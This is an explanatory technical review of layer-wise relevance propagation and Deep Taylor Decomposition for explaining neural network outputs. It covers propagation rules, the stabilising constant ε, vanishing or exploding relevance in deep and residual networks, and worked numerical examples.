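# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition in deep networks: vanishing relevance and the stabilising constant ε

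## What the two methods are and how they are related

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a technique for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from a number the network has computed, such as its score for the class "rooster" on one photograph, and divides that number among the photograph's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, and later researchers extended it to text and to large language models. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), which dates from the same year, is a mathematical framework that uses Taylor expansions to derive rules for dividing relevance. Taylor expansions are the standard way to approximate a function by a linear one near a chosen point.

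LRP passes relevance backwards through the network one layer at a time. In a network with many layers, the relevance that reaches the input may shrink towards zero (vanishing relevance), grow far too large relative to the output, or turn into noise. Many implementations also add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by nearly zero, but this changes the result. Researchers disagree about the remedy, though some of the disagreement arises only because people use the names LRP and DTD loosely.

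### Attributions and the backward pass

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, begin with the easy case of a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, where feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. The weight wᵢ alone would be a poor score because it is the same for every input, whether or not the feature is present. The sign of the score also matters. In a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others, buildings and cars should get positive scores and trees negative ones.

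A deep network offers no such ready-made sum. LRP gets round this by working on one neuron at a time. Neuron j takes inputs xᵢ from the layer below and multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ. The product zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i. The contributions plus a learned constant, the bias bⱼ, make up the pre-activation:

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to its pre-activation zⱼ. In most networks that LRP researchers have studied, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, zⱼ), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is an input to the next layer.

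To explain an output, LRP first runs the network forwards and stores every activation. It then gives the output neuron for the chosen class a relevance equal to that neuron's score, usually the score before the softmax (the final step that turns scores into probabilities). From there it works downwards. Each neuron j splits its relevance Rⱼ into portions Rᵢ←ⱼ, one for each of its inputs, and each neuron in the lower layer adds up the portions that come to it from above:

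Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged, without a separate rule. The procedure ends at the pixels and takes about as much computation as one gradient backward pass.

Bach and colleagues' main requirement for the split was conservation, meaning that the portions a neuron passes down must add up to the relevance it holds, Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ. If this holds for every neuron, the total relevance is the same at every layer and equals the output being explained. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to electric current, where conservation at each junction guarantees conservation in the whole circuit. Conservation is useful because it allows pixel scores to be read as shares of the output. If the scores add up to an output of 10, for example, a region that holds 2 accounts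 for a fifth of it. The scores can't be read this way when most of the relevance is lost before it reaches the pixels.

Conservation alone does not determine how to split the relevance, so a user of LRP has to choose a propagation rule on other grounds. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and they gave an example of a bad solution that satisfies conservation. It distributes relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives every input the same sign as the output, even inputs that counted against it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, added two trivial examples, which are to give every pixel an equal share or to give everything to the first pixel.

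### The propagation rules

The common rules differ in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. For example, suppose a neuron has no bias and two non-negative inputs that contribute +3 and −1, so its pre-activation is 2. Suppose its relevance is also 2.

LRP-0, the basic rule, shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The first input gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −1/2 × 2 = −1. These sum to 2, so relevance is conserved. A bias would absorb some of the relevance, because it is included in the denominator zⱼ but its share is not passed to any input. With a bias of 2, the pre-activation would be 4, and only half of the relevance would reach the two inputs. For this reason, Samek and colleagues write conservation with an "approximately equal" sign.

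The weakness of LRP-0 is the division. If the contributions were +3 and −2.9, the pre-activation would be 0.1, and a relevance of 2 would turn into portions of +60 and −58. These still add up to 2, but their size has little to do with the output. As zⱼ approaches zero the portions grow without limit. Bach and colleagues therefore added a stabiliser, which gives LRP-ε:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

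The sign function, taken as +1 at zero, ensures that ε always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.5, the example neuron passes down 3/2.5 × 2 = 2.4 and −1/2.5 × 2 = −0.8. These total 1.6, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.4. Implementations often use a far smaller value. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of an LRP package for the programming language Julia, gives a default of 0.000001. With that value, this neuron's portions differ from those of LRP-0 only in the sixth decimal place.

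In the same literature, ε also stands for quantities other than the stabiliser. In the 2015 DTD paper, it is the Taylor residual, the part of a function that a linear approximation misses. Normalisation layers such as LayerNorm, which rescale activations inside a network, use ε for a different small constant.

A different way to keep the denominator away from zero is to stop positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The z⁺ rule, which comes from DTD, ignores negative weights altogether:

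Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all the inputs of the neuron. In the example, the input that contributed +3 receives the whole relevance of 2, and the other receives none. The bias is not in the formula, so it absorbs no relevance. The 2017 tutorial gives a short program for the rule that copies the layer, replaces the copy's negative weights and bias with zero, runs the copy forwards, divides the relevance by the result, sends the quotient backwards through the copy, and multiplies by the original activations.

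The γ rule sits between LRP-0 and z⁺. It keeps the negative weights but enlarges the positive ones by a factor of 1 + γ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)) · Rⱼ

Samek and colleagues also include the bias in the denominator's sum, as an extra input with the constant value 1. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0. At γ = 1 the example's contributions count as +6 and −1, and the portions are 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and −1/5 × 2 = −0.4. As γ grows without limit, the negative portion disappears and the rule becomes z⁺. The simple formula assumes non-negative inputs. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised version that treats negative inputs symmetrically.

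| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing −1 | Total handed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| γ rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 2 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| z⁺ rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |

LRP-ε with ε = 0.5 and the γ rule with γ = 1 both give the first input a relevance of 2.4. LRP-ε scales both inputs' portions down by the same factor, so some relevance is lost, whereas the γ rule changes the ratio between them and keeps the total the same.

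The last of the common rules is older than γ and z⁺. The αβ rule of Bach and colleagues handles the positive and the negative contributions as two separate pools:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts of each contribution. The 2015 paper adds the two terms and requires α + β = 1, so its β has the opposite sign from the β in later work. Names such as LRP-α2β1 follow the later convention. LRP-α1β0 leaves out the negative contributions and, ignoring biases, is the same as the z⁺ rule when inputs are non-negative. The two rules differ when inputs are negative. For example, an input of −2 with a weight of −1.5 contributes +3, which LRP-α1β0 keeps but the z⁺ rule discards because the weight is negative.

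Because of these differences, not every LRP rule conserves relevance. Conservation holds for the idea behind LRP and for several rules, but the table includes an exception, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, is too general in stating that LRP satisfies conservation by construction. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classifies the rules more exactly by treating each layer's split as a matrix and checking whether the columns sum to one. The γ rule meets this condition. The αβ rule with β ≠ α − 1 does not, but its columns all have the same sum, so the whole layer's relevance changes by one known factor. LRP-ε does not meet even this weaker condition, because the stabiliser takes a larger fraction from neurons with small pre-activations than from neurons with large ones.

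### What Deep Taylor Decomposition adds

DTD supplies a reason for choosing one rule over another. Montavon and colleagues wrote in the 2015 paper that the choice among LRP rules had until then been "mainly heuristic", and they looked for a foundation in Taylor's theorem. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

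If x̃ is a root point, where f is zero, the first term vanishes and the output is split into one term per input, which can serve as that input's relevance. This works badly for a whole deep network because usable root points are hard to find and the network is far from linear between the root and the input. DTD therefore makes a separate expansion at each neuron, treating the neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs. The choice of root point then determines the propagation rule. When the inputs are ReLU activations, which cannot be negative, searching for a root among non-negative values gives the z⁺ rule. Other restrictions on the inputs, such as the fixed range of pixel intensities, give other rules for the first layer.

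### Why "LRP versus DTD" is a misleading contrast

LRP is a procedure that can use different rules, and DTD is a way of deriving those rules. They are therefore not competing algorithms, although the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives LRP and "DeepTaylor" separate entries. The original LRP paper also distinguished LRP from a Taylor series, because LRP needs no second point besides the input and does not require the network's functions to be differentiable. The DTD paper, written entirely by people who had also written the LRP paper, then set out to reconcile the two approaches. Its main result was that neuron-by-neuron Taylor expansion gives rules much like the earlier ones, with particular values for settings that users had chosen by hand.

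Later work extended the framework to more rules. Samek and colleagues list LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ rule as DTD rules, each with its own reference point for the expansion. By their account, the αβ rule falls outside DTD except at α = 1 and β = 0. On this reading, even the signed rule that people contrast with "Deep Taylor" is an instance of it, so a question such as "is DTD more stable than LRP?" has no definite answer unless the rules are specified.

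In practice, the comparison is usually between LRP-ε, which passes back both positive and negative portions of relevance, and the z⁺ rule, which passes back only positive ones. The 2017 tutorial named z⁺ and two companion rules for the first layer "deep Taylor LRP", and explanation software often offers this set as "Deep Taylor". The z⁺ calculation is also called LRP-α1β0 and excitation backprop, a name from a separate line of work.

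For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the phrase "within the DTD framework" has a second meaning. Transformers contain operations that the rules above do not cover, above all attention, which weighs the parts of the input against each other by multiplying activations together and applying a softmax. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as an extension of LRP within DTD. Here, this means expanding the softmax, the matrix products and the normalisation layers locally and deriving a rule for each, rather than using the z⁺ rule. On ordinary linear layers, AttnLRP uses LRP-ε by default and switches to the γ rule only in transformers that process images, where Achtibat and colleagues saw more noise. The 2015 paper uses a root point at some distance from the data, while AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual input and assigns what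 is left over to a bias term. A result in favour of "DTD" in a language model therefore does not support the positive rules that go by the same name in image classifiers.

### The competing remedies

One position in the dispute about deep networks is to keep the signed rule and take more care over ε. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that for linear layers, LRP-ε with ε = 0 is equivalent to gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Computed this way, the rule involves no division and so needs no stabiliser, whose value the paper calls "kind of arbitrary".

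Advocates of the positive rules prefer to remove the cancellation that makes a stabiliser necessary. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends the deep Taylor rules as the default. It reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. However, a positive rule does not show evidence against the explained class.

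Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, choose a rule for each layer rather than one for the whole network. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier, applying LRP-ε to its top, fully connected layers and LRP-α1β0 to the convolutional layers below. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such combinations, called composites, as empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule.

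The most sceptical position is to distrust the Taylor justification itself. To repeat the expansion at each layer, DTD has to assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that stays roughly constant as the inputs vary. The 2017 tutorial supports this assumption with an informal argument rather than a proof. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a first-order expansion of the softmax can miss the large effect of removing an input entirely, and so put relevance in the wrong place. If such doubts hold up, a derivation from DTD is no reason to prefer a rule, and each rule has to be judged by how it performs in tests.

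## How relevance shrinks, explodes or turns to noise as networks get deeper

A network with fifty layers divides relevance fifty times, so a fault too small to notice in one layer can determine what the heatmap looks like. At least three separate faults can produce a bad heatmap in a deep network, though users tend to report them all as numerical instability. Relevance can be lost between layers, so that the pixel scores add up to far less than the output. The total can be exactly right while the individual scores are thousands of times too large and cancel one another. The scores can also have a reasonable size and the right total, but change almost at random between two similar images. A check for one fault does not detect the others. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass some layers of a modern image classifier, complicate all three.

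### Leakage

The amount that leaks from one neuron follows from the definition of LRP-ε. The contributions zᵢⱼ add up to the pre-activation minus the bias, so the inputs together receive this share of neuron j's relevance:

(zⱼ − bⱼ) / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

With no bias and no stabiliser, the share of its relevance that a neuron passes down is 1. A positive bias on an active neuron lowers this share, as in the earlier example where half the relevance disappeared. A negative bias raises it. If the contributions sum to 3 and the bias is −1, the pre-activation is 2 and the neuron passes down 1.5 times the relevance it held. If the contributions sum to −1 and the bias is 3, the share is −0.5, so the relevance changes sign. Biases can therefore shrink, inflate or reverse the relevance a neuron passes down, whereas the stabiliser can only shrink it.

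Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, a paper on networks that compute in curved space, work out the stabiliser's effect on a whole layer without biases. LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly in such a layer, as long as no neuron that holds relevance has a pre-activation of zero. With a stabiliser, the layer loses

Σⱼ ε / (|zⱼ| + ε) · Rⱼ

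A neuron therefore loses 10% of its relevance when its pre-activation is nine times ε. At the common default of 0.000001, this affects only neurons whose pre-activation is almost exactly zero. Some users set ε to a quarter of the layer's typical (root-mean-square) pre-activation, and a neuron with a typical pre-activation then loses a fifth of its relevance.

Losses multiply from layer to layer. If every neuron passes on the same share, the fraction of the output that reaches the input is that share raised to the power of the number of layers:

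| Share kept per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

These shares are illustrative. Real neurons lose different fractions, and the loss in a particular network depends on its biases and pre-activations, so a user has to measure it by adding up the relevance at each layer.

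Uneven losses also distort the map. Suppose a layer holds relevance of +5 on one neuron and −3 on another, for a total of 2, and ε is 0.5. If the first neuron's pre-activation is 4.5, it keeps 90% of its relevance and passes down 4.5. If the second neuron's pre-activation is 0.5, it keeps half and passes down −1.5. The total rises from 2 to 3, although both neurons lost relevance. So when a layer holds both positive and negative relevance, the total can stay close to the output even if much relevance has been lost, because the positive and negative losses can offset each other.

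Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that normalising the attributions is enough to restore conservation, and Xiong and colleagues suggest a way to deal with the residual in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. But in a layer without biases, the simplest normalisation, dividing each neuron's portions by their sum, exactly undoes the stabiliser's scaling and gives LRP-0 again.

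### Amplification by cancelling contributions

LRP-0 can conserve relevance exactly and still give absurd scores. The portions of +60 and −58 in the earlier example add up to the right total, so checking conservation doesn't reveal the problem.

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measure this growth by ignoring the signs. Let p be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and |n| the size of its negative ones. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, p is larger than |n|. Under LRP-0, the absolute relevance that leaves the neuron is larger than the relevance that entered it by the factor

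(p + |n|) / (p − |n|)

Contributions of +3 and −1 give a factor of 2, and contributions of +3 and −2.9 give 59. The γ rule lowers the factor to 1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ), where c is |n|/p, the ratio of negative to positive contributions. Multiplying the largest factor from each layer gives an upper limit for the whole network. For example, if the negative contributions reach half the size of the positive ones in every layer, the limit for LRP-0 is 3 per layer, or about 59,000 over ten layers. With γ = 1, the ten-layer limit is about 165.

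Real scores usually stay well below such a limit, because it assumes that all the relevance passes through the worst neuron in each layer and that portions of opposite sign never cancel when they meet at a neuron below. Maeß and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of γ on two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 (a widely used network without residual connections) and an 11-layer network for handwritten digits, using 100 images for each. In both, raising γ reduced the largest amplification that the explanation could apply to an output. The VGG-16 heatmaps were visibly noisy at γ = 0.005. At γ = 0.3 the noise was gone, but the maps distinguished less well between classes.

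Koenen and Wright (2023) also warn, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, that LRP-0 and LRP-ε can both magnify relevance in very deep models until it approaches the limits of floating-point numbers, but they give no measurements. Rounding errors would become a problem long before the numbers overflowed, because single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. Once the positive and negative scores are about ten million times larger than their sum, the rounding error is as large as the sum.

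*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) attributes inflated positive and negative scores in neighbouring pixels to small LRP-0 denominators. Its evidence consists of heatmaps, the first of which come from a network of three fully connected layers that classified digits on uneven grey backgrounds with 91% validation accuracy. For VGG-16, the paper describes the unprocessed LRP-0 results as "quite disappointing". Heatmaps like these show that there is a problem with the scores, but they cannot separate the effect of small denominators from that of noisy gradients, which the next part describes.

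The αβ rule avoids the cancellation by dividing the positive and negative contributions by separate sums. Binder and colleagues derived limits on the range of the resulting scores per unit of relevance at the output. Under LRP-α1β0, which drops the negative contributions, the scores stay between 0 and 1 at any depth. Under LRP-α2β1, which keeps them, the range can grow exponentially with depth. Its limit is 3 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n layers, or 786,432 at ten layers. Because the two sums are separate, neither limit depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients is a product of weight norms.

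### Noise, and why LRP-0 inherits it from the gradient

Relevance can turn to noise even when the scores are neither too large nor too small. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how a network's gradient changes with its input, to help explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with one number as input, one number as output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

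They also proved how fast this happens. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output whose neurons are all active, and each path adds the product of its weights. For two typical inputs, half of a layer's neurons are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the proportion of active paths that the two inputs share, so the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

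Shattering is a different problem from vanishing or exploding gradients. Under the standard initialisation in the theorem, the variance of the gradient stays at 1 at any depth, but the gradient's pattern is lost. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) goes further than the theorem when it cites shattering as making gradients larger, as well as more variable and less informative, with every added layer. The theorem has two limits. It describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. Also, two nearly identical photographs share more active neurons than a typical pair of inputs, so their gradients should lose their similarity more slowly.

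Shattering matters for LRP because, in a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. The proof works down from the output f. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has relevance equal to its activation times the gradient:

Rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

This is true at the top, where the relevance is f itself and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. If neuron j is active, its activation equals its pre-activation, so dividing by zⱼ leaves only the gradient, Rⱼ / zⱼ = ∂f/∂zⱼ. If it is inactive, both its relevance and its gradient are zero, and it passes nothing down. Substituting this into the LRP-0 rule gives the relevance of an input i in the layer below:

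Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ · Rⱼ / zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The last step uses the chain rule, so the same relation holds one layer further down and, by repetition, at the pixels. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this from a more general result and credit two research groups with earlier proofs in 2016. Because of this equivalence, a shattered gradient also makes the LRP-0 heatmap noisy, and passing relevance back layer by layer does not by itself prevent this.

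It also changes the usual account of small denominators. In a ReLU network, a neuron's relevance is its pre-activation times a gradient, so the relevance shrinks with the denominator and their ratio stays finite. The neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 and a relevance of 2 must have a gradient of 20. Large opposing scores still occur, but they come from large gradients multiplying contributions that cancel, rather than from the division. This is another reason the limits derived by Maeß and colleagues are loose, since their amplification factor is highest for barely active neurons, which tend to hold little relevance.

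The protection depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-ε, with a negligible ε, amounts to replacing the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, this ratio equals the slope. For tanh, which also passes through zero, it stays close to the slope when the input is small. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. On handwritten digits, they found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero), with the scores concentrated on a few pixels. They speculated that the unbounded ratio caused this.

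Binder and colleagues made the best measurements of noise for trained networks. For each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, they made two sets of altered copies, either by adding random noise or by changing the colours and brightness. They averaged the attribution maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages, which is small for a method whose maps vary little from copy to copy. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with residual connections, with 25 copies per set, the median distance for gradient × input was 337 times that for LRP-α1β0 when noise was added, and 819 times when the colours and brightness were changed.

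Most of that gap was a difference in scale. When Binder and colleagues rescaled every averaged map to the same length, the ratios fell to 5.4 and 2.7. Against LRP-α2β1, which keeps negative relevance, they were 2.4 and 1.2. On another network, EfficientNet-V2-S, gradient × input was slightly more consistent than LRP-α2β1 under colour changes. So gradient × input, and with it LRP-0, is usually noisier than the αβ rules in trained image classifiers, but by a small factor rather than the hundreds in the raw figures. Users also need more than consistency from a heatmap, since one that never changed would do best on this test.

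### What residual connections do to the flow

Each block in a residual network adds its input to the output of its layers. This greatly reduces shattering. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations across a batch of inputs, the correlation between gradients falls only with the square root of the depth. For a 100-layer network of this kind, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the output of each block's layers is scaled down to a tenth before the addition. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation would be practically zero.

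In a residual network, LRP has to divide relevance between the block and the shortcut at every addition. Giving the full amount to both would double the total at each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. Dividing it in proportion to their signed contributions conserves the total but can produce large shares of opposite sign. For example, if the shortcut carries 3 and the block adds −2.9, their sum is 0.1, so the shortcut receives 30 times the relevance and the block −29 times.

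The best-known account of what goes wrong in practice is the GitHub issue *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, in which users and developers of Zennit, a PyTorch package for LRP, try to diagnose a fault. A user had applied LRP to a photograph of a castle, with the γ rule (γ = 0.25) in the lower layers and versions of LRP-ε above. Nearly all the visible relevance sat in a few small spots, and the same happened with other images and other mixtures of rules. The rest of the map also contained relevance, but the scores in the spots were so large that ordinary colour scales hid it.

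The user traced the problem to the denominators and found that the result depended on how the code kept them away from zero. One rule in the posted script may have caused the problem, because it adds a positive constant even to negative pre-activations, which can push them closer to zero. A maintainer then summed the relevance in each layer of the smaller ResNet-18 and reported that residual connections could also make contributions vanish. Setting γ to 4 gave better totals than the default settings. The maintainer concluded that Zennit could not offer one solution for every case.

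Another contributor found a more specific cause in the γ rule, which assumes that only neurons with positive outputs hold relevance. In a plain ReLU network this is true. In a residual network, the last layer of a block feeds the addition before any ReLU, so a negative value there can still affect the sum and hold relevance. Take a neuron with contributions of +2 and −3, and so a pre-activation of −1. The γ rule enlarges the positive contribution, which moves the denominator towards zero:

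| γ | Denominator | Input contributing +2 receives | Input contributing −3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 × R | 3 × R |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −5 × R | 6 × R |
| 0.5 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 4 | 7 | 1.43 × R | −0.43 × R |

At γ = 4 the denominator is far from zero again, which may be why that setting helped, but both portions now have the wrong sign. The contributor proposed favouring negative contributions whenever the pre-activation is negative, so that the denominator always grows in magnitude. In a small trial, this kept the total relevance at the input within bounds and gave heatmaps that looked sensible.

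Another comment in the GitHub discussion reports an artefact caused by ResNet-50's shortcuts. Where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps, the shortcut applies a one-pixel-wide filter that moves two pixels at a time. The filter reads only one position in four, so relevance returning through the shortcut can reach only those positions. The commenter posted heatmaps showing the artefact and knew of no remedy except to leave these shortcuts out of the explanation.

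The arithmetic of the γ rule is easy to confirm, and several people saw the concentrated spots in independent implementations. But the thread's only evidence is a handful of images and printouts. Nobody there measured how often the fault occurs or how much each suspected cause contributes.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues tested a rule for residual connections more systematically in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (ECCV 2024). They use the z⁺ rule in the ordinary layers and, at each addition, divide the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two signals. If the shortcut contributes 3 and the block −2.9, the shortcut receives 51% of the relevance and the block 49%. The shares are never negative and always add up to one. The drawback is that a block that lowered the activation still gets positive relevance. Bach and colleagues had rejected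 splitting by absolute size for the same reason.

Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 ImageNet images by adding up the relevance at the inputs to the network, its first block and its last block. Each total matched the probability that ResNet-50 had given to the class, so relevance was conserved. They then tested the heatmaps on 1,000 images by restoring pixels in order of relevance (insertion) and removing them in the same order (deletion). A good heatmap makes the class probability rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, so the score is the insertion result minus the deletion result. Grad-CAM, the strongest of the established methods on ImageNet, uses the last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions.

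| Method, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Insertion minus deletion (%) |
|---|---|
| Original LRP | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.1 |
| z⁺, no relevance through unmodified shortcuts, raw map | 37.6 |
| The same, rounded to eight levels | 51.0 |
| z⁺, equal split at every shortcut, rounded | 51.7 |
| z⁺, proportional split at every shortcut, rounded | 54.5 |

The rule for shortcuts accounts for little of the improvement. Sending no relevance through the shortcuts that carry a signal unchanged lowers the score by only 3.5 points. Rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels, which Otsuki and colleagues did because the raw scores concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, adds 13.4 points. (The variant in the rounding test can be identified only by its matching scores.) Without the rounding, the method scores about the same as Grad-CAM. Rounding also means that the heatmap no longer adds up to the output.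 The large gap between the original LRP and the raw map could come from the z⁺ rule as much as from the treatment of shortcuts, since the experiment does not vary them separately.

The over-concentrated raw scores resemble the spots in the Zennit discussion, but they occurred with a rule that conserves relevance, has no negative portions and never divides by a difference between large numbers. Leakage and cancellation therefore cannot explain every concentrated heatmap from a residual network.

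## The case for keeping signed LRP and handling ε with care

Users who get a noisy or faded heatmap can keep the signed rule, LRP-ε, and change only how they handle ε. On this view, many failures blamed on LRP come from a stabiliser that is too small to filter noise, too large for its layer, or added with the wrong sign. The main reason to keep the signed rule is that negative relevance holds information that a positive map lacks.

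Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, argue for using a signed rule in ISNet, their method for training classifiers to ignore backgrounds, because a background feature can decide a prediction by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into three classes, and a letter in one corner lowers the scores of two of them. The third class then wins because of the letter, even though the letter added nothing to its score. The letter appears only in the heatmaps for the two losing classes, as negative relevance.

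### How ε changes scale, ranking and sign

Take a neuron without a bias whose two inputs contribute +5 and −4.9, and give it a relevance of 1. Its pre-activation is 0.1.

| ε | Input contributing +5 | Input contributing −4.9 | Total handed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.55 | −4.45 | 0.09 |

Within one neuron, ε scales both portions by the same factor, so their signs and ratio stay the same. Setting ε to 1 cuts the sum of their absolute values from 99 to 9, but the neuron also loses 91% of its relevance.

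The stabiliser limits how much cancellation can inflate the scores, because it keeps the denominator's magnitude at least ε. For this neuron, the absolute scores can sum to at most 9.9 / ε, which is 9.9 when ε = 1 and 9.9 million at the common default of 0.000001. A stabiliser that small prevents division by zero but does almost nothing to limit the inflation.

In a layer of several neurons, ε can also change the ranking of the inputs and the signs of their scores, because it removes the largest fraction of relevance from neurons with small pre-activations. Suppose the neuron above receives its +5 from input A and its −4.9 from input B. A second neuron receives +8 from B and +2 from input C, so its pre-activation is 10, and its relevance is also 10.

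| ε | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −41 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 25 | −16.6 | 1.98 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3.51 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

At ε = 1, the first neuron keeps 9% of its relevance and the second keeps 91%. B's negative score from the first neuron therefore shrinks much more than its positive score from the second. B's total score changes from negative to positive, and B moves from last place to second. At ε = 10, it ranks first.

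To see which version is more accurate, suppose the gradient above these two neurons stays constant, so each unit of the first neuron's activation adds 10 to the output and each unit of the second's adds 1. Removing A pushes the first neuron's pre-activation below zero, so its activation falls from 0.1 to 0 and the output falls by 1. Removing B raises the first neuron to 5 and lowers the second to 2, so the output rises by 49 − 8 = 41. LRP-0 therefore matches B's real effect exactly but gives A a relevance fifty times its real effect. Setting ε to 1 brings A's relevance much closer to its real effect but gives B's the wrong sign.

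In a deep network, the gradient is unlikely to stay constant over such a large change, which is a reason to distrust the −41 as well. But the example shows that damping is risky. It helps where large scores are misleading, and a user cannot judge whether they are misleading from a small pre-activation alone.

### A guard against zero or a filter for noise

Researchers use ε for two purposes that call for very different values. One is to guard against division by zero. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) describes ε this way and recommends a small value. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses an ε as low as 10⁻¹⁶ in a rule that includes only positive contributions. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁶ to a denominator of 0.001 does not change it.

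The other purpose of ε is to filter noise. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to networks that process sequences, notes that ε absorbs relevance when a neuron's contributions are weak or contradict one another. A large ε therefore tends to keep only the most salient parts of an explanation.

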